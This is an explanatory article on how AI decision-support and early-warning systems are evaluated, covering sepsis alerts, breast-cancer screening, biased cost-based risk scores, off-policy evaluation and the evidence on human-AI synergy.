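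X and Y form the Pareto frontier, the set of options where doing better on one goal means doing worse on another. Zhao recommends showing this frontier when people disagree about a trade-off, because a single weighted score hides the disagreement. Zhao also recommends repeating the analysis with different weights. If a small change in the weights leads to a very different policy, there is a problem with how the designers specified the goals, and they should not declare a winner.

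Weights are a poor way to express absolute limits. If a program assigns a penalty of 100 to giving penicillin to an allergic patient, it will recommend penicillin whenever the expected benefits score more than 100. It is safer to remove the drug from the patient's list of options.

### Stating when each option is best

A ranking is more useful if it comes with the conditions that would change it. For the pump, these are simple: it keeps running below 6%, is inspected between 6% and 70%, and is stopped above 70%. In cancer care, they involve scans, biopsies and how much treatment the patient can tolerate, and no single formula covers them. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM system, MedGPT Clinical Explorer, that writes these conditions out.

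The system first sets out the known facts, the missing ones and the goals of treatment. It then proposes three distinct treatments and two variations, and lists the standard treatment separately. It weighs the likely benefits and risks of each, then revises or removes any treatment with serious flaws. Finally, it ranks the rest and lists checks that could change the plan, with a next step for each possible result.

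In one case, a 68-year-old patient depended on oxygen because of lung disease, and their cancer seemed to have returned. Radiotherapy might control the tumour but could permanently injure the lungs. The system ranked cautious local radiotherapy first. If tests confirmed the recurrence and showed that the lungs could tolerate treatment, doctors would go ahead and might consider more intensive radiotherapy. If the tests showed otherwise, they would switch to gentler palliative care. If the results remained unclear, they would keep to the cautious option and reassess.

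In an offline test, 250 physicians wrote plans for 40 such cases, and AI models scored how fully each plan met requirements set by 20 senior specialists. Plans averaged 53 out of 100 when physicians had no help, 61 with reference material from the same knowledge base and 66 with the system. They improved most in naming alternative treatments and the conditions for choosing them. These results are encouraging, but the test did not measure whether fuller plans improve patient outcomes. The conditions were also not always dependable. When the researchers changed the facts in 48 scenarios, 13 of the system's responses met every requirement, 23 needed a clinician's review and 12 had a clear gap, such as a missing prerequisite or fallback.

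Wang and colleagues describe the ranking itself as heuristic. A ranking by expected utility would need calibrated estimates of how much a treatment would help a particular patient, but the numbers behind this ranking are not such estimates.

### Why a risk score may not show what helps

The pump calculation depends on the causal claim that repairing a faulty pump prevents its failure. A risk score estimates only the chance of failure, not the effect of a repair. Suppose one pump has a 60% chance of failing this month because its casing is corroded, and a new bearing would lower this only to 55%. Another has a 30% chance because its bearing is worn, and a new one would lower this to 3%. Ranking by risk puts the corroded pump first. But if a failure costs 60, a new bearing saves an average of 3 in failure costs on the corroded pump and about 16 on the other. If the job costs 10, only the pump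 with the lower risk is worth repairing.

The treatment effect of an action is the difference between what would happen with it and without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so a randomised trial gives the treatment to a randomly chosen group of patients and compares their outcomes with those of the others.

Risk is still a good guide when a treatment lowers everyone's risk by a similar proportion, as Djulbegovic and colleagues assume most medical treatments do. A drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks lowers a 40% risk by 10 percentage points and a 4% risk by 1. Ranking by risk fails when the action cannot help the cases at highest risk, or when a risk is low only because of care already given, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma.

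### Testing a new policy on old decisions

Nobody can run a trial of every policy a program might propose, and trying untested ones on patients is rarely safe, as *Beyond Prediction* (2025) notes. So researchers often use off-policy evaluation, which uses records of decisions made under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would have done.

One method gives more weight to choices that were rare under the old policy. Suppose a plant has records of alarms on 100 old pumps and 100 new ones, and wants to estimate the average cost if engineers had inspected them all. They inspected 90 of the old pumps, at an average total cost of 9, and 10 of the new pumps, at an average of 5. A plain average of the inspected pumps gives 8.6, which is too high because most of them were old. The method instead weights each record by the inverse of the pump's chance of being inspected, so each new pump counts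 ten times and each old one about 1.1 times. The weighted average is 7, which is correct for equal numbers of old and new pumps.

But ten pumps now supply half the weight, so one failure among them would change the answer considerably. Statisticians measure this problem with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. Here, the 100 inspected pumps have an effective sample size of about 36. The problem is worse for long plans. If the old decisions match the new policy half the time at each of ten steps, only about one record in a thousand matches throughout.

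Another method fits a model to predict the result of each action and uses those predictions to fill in results missing from the records. Its estimates vary less but are wrong if the model is wrong. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two and, with enough data, are accurate if either one is right.

All these methods depend on two assumptions, which *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) sets out formally. The first, called overlap, is that the old policy must sometimes have led to each action in every kind of case. If engineers always stopped overheated pumps, the records cannot show what happens when one keeps running. A large dataset does not guarantee overlap, since millions of records may include almost no examples of a rare treatment for a rare condition.

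The second assumption is that there is no hidden confounding: the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who relies partly on intuition that never reaches the chart. If doctors give a strong drug to patients who look sicker than their test results suggest, more of those patients will die, and the drug will seem harmful. Researchers cannot rule this out from the records alone, but they can assume a certain amount of hidden influence and calculate the range of results it allows. They can trust the estimate more if the range is narrow, but need more data if it is wide.

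Researchers also overestimate how well a policy performs if they choose it and score it on the same records, as *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) points out. A policy can score well by fitting chance patterns in those records, so the final test needs records that weren't used to choose the policy.

Sepsis is the most familiar test case. A program called the AI Clinician, published in 2018, learned from intensive care records how to dose fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs. Learning from such records is difficult, according to Zhao, because the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons the records only partly capture. Zhao treats a good off-policy result as an early step, to be followed by stress tests, trials in working hospitals and monitoring after launch. Such a result can help researchers choose which policies to test further,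 but it does not show what happens when clinicians alter, delay or ignore the advice.

### When the score predicts the wrong thing

A program can accurately rank people by the wrong outcome. US health systems and insurers use risk scores to select patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, these scores cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used score with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The score automatically identified the top 3% for the programme, and the hospital asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

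At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients with the same score also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. The score did not use race. Its designers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, which it did about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

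But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Because less was spent on their care, a score that predicted cost accurately understated how ill Black patients were. If Black and white patients with equal scores had been equally healthy, the Black share of the automatically selected group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

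To isolate the cause, the researchers trained three new scores in the same way and changed only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the score predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses. Compared with the cost score, the illness score nearly doubled the Black share of the group but was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since the patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs rather than 16.5%.

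Doctors' judgment corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted illness at each score level.

The manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost and reduced the bias by 84%. Designers can also look for this problem earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compares possible target outcomes using the records of only 1,024 patients.

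The new target is much better, but it is still a proxy. The programme was meant for the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding out who would benefit is a causal problem, which a better prediction of illness does not solve.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

Acting on an accurate score can make outcomes worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer receive radiotherapy,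 even though their tumours respond better to it than slow-growing ones do.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. Under the new policy, therefore, 20 fewer patients survive for six months, and the patients who still receive radiotherapy get only its side effects.

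The AUC, a common measure of a model's accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It now rises from 60% to about 71% because the gap between the two groups has widened. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But beneficial changes also disrupt calibration, as when engineers replaced the pumps' bearings after every alarm, and they can lower the AUC too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has not affected outcomes, so a hospital that kept only such models would keep the ones that didn't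 help patients. Either doctors gave the same treatments as before, or they changed treatment only where it made no difference.

Retraining the cancer model on the new records would reinforce the mistake, because the lower survival of the untreated patients would make the case for withholding radiotherapy look stronger. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to everyone with a predicted survival below 10%, it may exclude all patients who have had certain stem-cell transplants. ECMO may later improve enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital's records won't show this if none of them receive it.

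These cases are hypothetical, and the proof does not show how often such harm occurs. It covers only a single yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations, however, harmful models with a rising AUC appeared even when treatment effects were not extreme. As in the example, doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

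*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes a partial remedy: giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer models that predict the outcome under each treatment, which require large trials or records without hidden confounding. To find out whether a model helps, they recommend giving it to some clinicians at random and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians do not have it. Comparing patients before and after the model's introduction would also pick up the effects of everything else that changed in the hospital. In the radiotherapy example, a randomised comparison would show more deaths among patients whose doctors had the model, however accurate its predictions were.

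## Do these systems detect risks sooner, and does that help?

People who say an early-warning system works may mean that it flags a problem before staff notice it, that staff act sooner because of it, or that fewer people come to harm. Each of these can be true without the next. A sepsis alert might appear three hours before the nurse would have become suspicious, but it won't lead to earlier treatment if the only doctor on duty is busy with another emergency. Even if the doctor comes at once and starts antibiotics, the antibiotics won't help a patient whose fever is a reaction to a drug.

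### Does the alert come before staff notice?

Sepsis is a good test because early treatment works better and many hospitals already use alerts for it. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to more than half of US hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not promptly treated with antibiotics, or about one for every 38 patients it flagged.

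The Epic sepsis model's AUC was 63%, where guessing gives 50%, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes part of the gap to Epic defining the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model trained on that definition learns to recognise when a clinician suspects sepsis.

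In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much this mattered across 77,582 stays at the same hospital. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUC was 87%. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, it fell to 62%. When they also excluded scores from after staff had ordered a first test or treatment, it was 47%, slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered something before the patient met the definition, so most of the apparent prediction came after someone had already noticed a problem.

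Those results are for an old model, which more than 100 healthcare organisations still used in August 2025. Its replacement, released in 2022, was by then running in 731 hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the new model on its own records. The new model did better than the old one at every site, with an AUC between 82% and 92%. At a cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases, it flagged those patients before staff ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the health system.

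That is real evidence of earlier detection, but it probably overstates the model's performance somewhat. Staff could see the alerts, and the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient with failing organs, that patient then counts as a case the model predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this and note that sepsis rates did not change after the launch, which suggests that the effect was small. The study also left out the 10% to 30% of sepsis patients at each site who met the definition within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. The model cannot score these patients reliably.

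Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided the problem of visible alerts by studying the new model while it ran silently at three hospitals near Boston. Without local tuning, it caught 62% of cases, a median of two hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis. But in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before that point. Clinicians answering a survey may be quicker to suspect sepsis than clinicians on a busy ward. Even so, a model that detects sepsis two hours before the patient meets the definition may often be no earlier than the doctor.

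### The arithmetic of alerts

Suppose a hospital uses the alert from the first section, which has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, to screen 10,000 patients, 2% of whom have sepsis. It flags 160 of the 200 patients with sepsis and 980 patients without it, so only 14% of its 1,140 alerts are correct. If a nurse spends ten minutes on each alert, the work takes 190 hours, 163 of them spent on patients who do not have sepsis. To make half the alerts correct without missing more cases, the designers would have to raise the specificity to 98.4%.

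Tuttle and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern at the Boston hospitals, where 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, or about six false alerts for each correct one. That calculation counts each hospital stay once, but the model rescores patients every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. When they checked the scores hour by hour and counted an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for each correct one.

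Wong and colleagues calculated that muting the alert for eight hours after it goes off would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones would still be false. In the Boston data, the same mute lowered the hour-by-hour AUC from 62% to 53%. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the mute then silences the alert when it would have been useful.

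A nurse who has checked six patients without sepsis for every one with it learns, correctly, that the next alert is probably false. This leads to alert fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly or not at all, even to correct alerts. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. If staff in the example above acted on a random 13% of alerts, they would reach about 21 of the 200 patients with sepsis, and sensitivity would fall from 80% on paper to about 10% in practice.

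The number of alerts can also jump without any change to the software. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, because the remaining patients were sicker. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but a ward with too few nurses still cannot respond to them all.

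Designers can keep the alert burden low, as they did with COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego. It compares each patient with those in its training data and marks the case "indeterminate" if the patient is too different. Earlier work found that this cut false alarms by 75%. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that COMPOSER produced 235 alerts a month in two emergency departments, or fewer than two per nurse. Nurses closed only 5.9% of them without giving a response. A later version, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, passes uncertain cases to an LLM, which assesses whether the patient has sepsis or a condition that resembles it, such as heart failure or a blood clot in the lung.

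### Do staff act sooner?

Randomised trials have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews two trials in emergency departments where treatment sped up. In one, with 598 sepsis patients, the alert also went automatically to a pharmacist, and the median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In the other, at a Thai hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time there fell only from 50 minutes to 46, because care was already fast.

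The pharmacist trial used Epic's first model, which in Michigan did no better than guessing before treatment began. An alert can speed up care even when the doctor already suspects sepsis. If the doctor has not ordered the drug, or the order is waiting in a queue, a message to the pharmacist may save 40 minutes.

In a trial by Scott and colleagues, hospitals switched on a machine-learning alert for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, in random order. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, 39.0% of patients received early treatment with the alert and 38.9% without it, and the time to antibiotics did not change materially. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled the randomised trials published up to June 2024. In the four that reported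 time to antibiotics, patients received antibiotics an average of five minutes sooner with alerts, a difference that chance could easily explain.

After COMPOSER's launch, 84.6% of patients received antibiotics on time, against an expected 82.8%. This is a fairer measure than comparing waits by how the nurse answered the alert, though that comparison looks more impressive. For an 80-year-old man with typical test results, the predicted wait for antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse answered "Will Notify MD Immediately" and 14.5 hours if the nurse answered "No Infection Suspected". But nurses call the doctor for patients who look infected, and doctors treat such patients faster anyway.

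### Do fewer patients die?

The most striking claims about lives saved come from studies without random assignment. TREWS, a machine-learning system from Johns Hopkins University, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 sepsis patients whom it had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. Patients died less often, had less organ failure and went home sooner if a clinician confirmed the alert. TREWS monitored all of these patients, so the study compared responses to alerts rather than care with and without the system. Staff who confirm an alert may have more time for their patients, and patients whose sepsis is easy to confirm may also be easier to treat.

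Before-and-after studies are more useful because they measure what happens when a hospital introduces a system, though other changes can also affect the results. Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 sepsis patients over 705 days before COMPOSER's launch and 145 days after it. After the launch, 9.5% of patients died. A statistical model based on the earlier period predicted that 11.4% would have died without the system, or 22 more deaths in five months.

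But the death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 percentage points. The other 1.1 points, more than half of the estimated benefit, depend on the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. That forecast may be right, since it accounted for changes in the patients. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The study included only patients with sepsis, so it could not measure any harm from unnecessary antibiotics given to other patients.

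*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) includes patients without sepsis. It covers 101,138 hospital visits in one healthcare system, 14,254 of them in the four months after staff could see Epic's alerts. Among all inpatients, 1.21% died, compared with an expected 1.82%, and the share of patients given antibiotics was 43.5% instead of 47.0%. The fall in antibiotic use is encouraging because critics fear that sepsis alerts will increase it.

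Deaths in the hospital fell by a third, which is too much to credit to the alert alone. Kamran and colleagues note that sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis. Recorded sepsis also became less common after the launch, which suggests that the patients, or the way staff recorded their illnesses, had changed.

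Alerts for general deterioration have similar evidence. The 11 hospitals of RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey connected an Epic risk score directly to their rapid response teams, which treat patients who suddenly get worse. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* reports that deaths among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, while the teams' visits rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of hospital stays. The rise in visits makes a real effect more plausible because it shows that staff changed what they did. However, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) reports only that the alerts were "associated with" fewer deaths.

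Random assignment deals with these problems, but most of the randomised trials were small. Ein Alshaeba and colleagues found seven trials, with 3,409 sepsis patients in total. When they pooled the results, the odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the data were compatible with anything from 40% lower to 18% higher. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend screening for sepsis.

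A much larger trial, SCREEN, appeared after their search ended. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, randomly divided 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals into nine groups. The groups switched on sepsis alerts one after another, usually two months apart, until all had them. The software ran on every ward from the start, but it showed no alerts until the ward's group switched them on. It used a simple rule, without machine learning. An alert went off if a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

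Staff responded to the visible alerts. In the 12 hours after an alert, they ordered fluids for 14.4% of patients when the alert was visible and 6.8% when it was hidden. Lactate tests were done for 14.2% of patients with visible alerts and 10.3% with hidden ones. The table gives the main outcomes for the 60,055 patients, as reported by Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials.

| Outcome | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden | After adjustment |
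|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | Risk 15% lower |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | Risk 14% lower |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | Odds 12% lower |
| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | Odds 24% higher |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | Odds 20% higher |
| New *C. difficile* bowel infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | Odds 30% higher |

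Before adjustment, the alert made no difference to deaths. The adjustment matters so much because the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021 and, by design, most patients with visible alerts came later than most of those without. Patients with visible alerts were more likely to have weakened immune systems, and 11.8% of them had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. If sicker patients died no more often than healthier ones, something must have helped them, and the researchers had published their analysis plan beforehand. But the result depends on how well a statistical model separated the effect of the alert from that of a pandemic.

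The size of the benefit also raises doubts. The researchers estimated that screening 206 patients prevents one death, or about 143 deaths among patients with visible alerts. Yet the alerts led to fluids within 12 hours for only about 330 more patients than would otherwise have had them. Antibiotics and blood cultures also became more common, and nurses may have watched flagged patients more closely in unrecorded ways, but 143 fewer deaths is still a lot to expect from changes on this scale. Bowel infections also increased, which is consistent with the extra treatment causing some harm, since antibiotics can cause these infections.

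SCREEN is still the best evidence that sepsis alerts save lives, and it makes a modest benefit more likely than not. However, NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines* reports that the 2026 international guidelines recommend other screening tools over the rule SCREEN tested, because that rule misses too many cases. A better detector might save more lives, but neither TREWS nor COMPOSER has yet shown this in a randomised trial as large as SCREEN.

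### Breast cancer screening

The evidence for AI in breast cancer screening is considerably stronger. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to one supported by software. The software gave each image a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

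The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years if it was the woman's last. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening, and interval cancers tend to be aggressive. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

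MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The best estimate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial passed. It would have failed with a margin of 15%. At the upper end of the confidence interval, AI would have led to about 17 more interval cancers among about 53,000 women.

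The trial shows that one radiologist can safely replace two for many women, if a 20% margin is acceptable, but not that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University reported "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, but there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Aggressive interval cancers were also fewer with AI, 43 against 59, but this calls for the same caution because the researchers report it only as a description.

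The higher sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret, because of overdiagnosis. This means finding a cancer that would never have troubled the woman, so that she has unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. The trial's figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. The other 65 or so extra cancers would probably not have become apparent within two years. Some will have been dangerous tumours that AI found at least one screening round earlier, but others may have been harmless. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity equally.

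The types of cancer found make overdiagnosis somewhat less of a concern. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity did not improve for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are a major source of overdiagnosis. Later screening rounds could provide more evidence. They should find fewer dangerous cancers if AI mainly finds those sooner, while overdiagnosis would leave the total number of cancers found permanently higher. MASAI did not compare deaths from breast cancer, so it cannot show whether AI-supported screening saves lives.

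Callbacks in mammography screening were also more often correct than sepsis alerts are, even though sepsis is several times as common among the patients monitored for it as cancer was among the women screened. Fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, but with a specificity of 98.5%, roughly three in ten of those called back for more tests had it. The software also fits more easily into existing work. A sepsis alert interrupts a nurse who is doing something else, while a radiologist was going to look at the mammogram anyway, and the AI reduced the radiologists' workload.

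### Counting savings from fraud and fault alerts

The same arithmetic applies outside medicine, where the benefit is usually a sum of money. Suppose a benefits agency screens 10,000 claims, 2% of them fraudulent, with software as accurate as the alert in the earlier example. It correctly flags 160 claims and wrongly flags 980, each of which may put an honest claimant under investigation. (A later section covers wrongful accusations.)

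If each claim is worth $2,000, the agency could announce very different savings. The flagged claims total $2.28 million, but the fraudulent ones among them total only $320,000. If investigators would have caught 60 of the 160 fraudulent claims without the software, the software has saved $200,000. If checking the 1,140 flagged claims costs an extra $150 each, or $171,000, the net saving is $29,000, before counting the losses to honest claimants whose payments are delayed. An agency that announces only one figure should therefore state what it compared that figure with.

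Savings from equipment alerts are harder to count, because nobody can observe when a replaced bearing would have failed. If the plant counts every alarm as a breakdown avoided, and only one alarm in seven is right, it overstates the number sevenfold. It could get a better figure by switching on the alarms in one building after another in random order, as SCREEN did with wards, and comparing the full cost of repairs and stoppages with and without them. Computer operations teams could do the same with fault alerts for groups of servers. A benefits agency can investigate a random sample of the claims its software did not flag to estimate how much fraud the software missed.

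## Do people decide better with the system than without it?

An accurate alert or a good list of options is useful only if it helps the person who receives it decide better. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, a system working alone 90%, and the doctor with the system 80%. The system improves the doctor's results by ten percentage points, which researchers call augmentation, but the two together still do ten points worse than the system alone. Human-AI synergy means that a person and a system together do better than either does alone, which in this example would require more than 90%.

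### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) draws 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine results from very different tasks, the paper uses Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

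On average, people did much better with AI than without it (g = 0.64), a gain known as augmentation. But people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between set options (g = −0.27). They seemed to do better when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), though chance could explain that gain. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in decision support.

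Many of the participants were students or people paid to do small online tasks, and results varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular hospital. Most of the AI was also older and did not generate text. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers from 420 papers. Again, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have misread some. Even so, the two analyses share almost no studies, so outdated AI is unlikely to explain why the combination did worse.

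Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis included the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not whether people using AI did better than the AI alone.

In the new analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work may be a better use of people than asking them to approve or reject a complete answer, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

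### Did people have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* that the experiments in the 2024 analysis underestimate what people and AI can do together. They reviewed all 74 papers in that analysis and recorded how each study treated its participants. In a typical study, participants came for a single session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never learned which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies showed any participants the correct answer after each case.

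This feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its advice. Human-AI combinations tended to beat the better of the two alone when people got both explanations and feedback (g = 0.30), but did worse when they got explanations without feedback (g = −0.31). Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps only if people can find out how reliable the AI is. Someone who sees the correct answers can learn, for example, that the AI is usually wrong when it bases a diagnosis on a single blood test.

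The negative result is fairly firm, but the positive one is not. It comes from only 24 comparisons, and its 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the real effect could be zero or slightly negative. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others at random, so the ones with feedback may have had easier tasks or more motivated participants. The pattern held when the researchers allowed for other features of the studies one at a time, but they call their own reanalysis "by no means definitive". (A later section covers what explanations do in general.)

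Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in an experiment. A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert may finish her shift before anyone knows whether the patient had sepsis. If the patient received antibiotics anyway and recovered, nobody may ever know. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback makes learning difficult, so a hospital would probably have to review old alerts and tell staff how the patients fared.

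### How a reviewer can add errors

Having a person review a system's recommendations can increase errors, because a reviewer who can correct a wrong recommendation can also overturn a right one. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. If a reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong ones, 30 errors remain. If the same reviewer overturns 3% of the 950 right ones, that adds 28.5 errors on average, for a total of 58.5.

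The reviewer spots errors much better than random guessing would, but still makes decisions worse overall because there are far more right recommendations to spoil than wrong ones to fix, just as patients without sepsis far outnumbered those with it. The table shows how this reviewer would affect three systems.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
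|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and v the share of right ones that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × v. For yes-or-no recommendations, this means that more than half of the reviewer's changes must be right. This reviewer makes no net difference to the number of errors if the system is wrong about 7% of the time, but reduces errors if the system is less accurate than that and adds them if it is more accurate. An organisation that upgrades its software and keeps the same review process could therefore lose some of the benefit of the upgrade.

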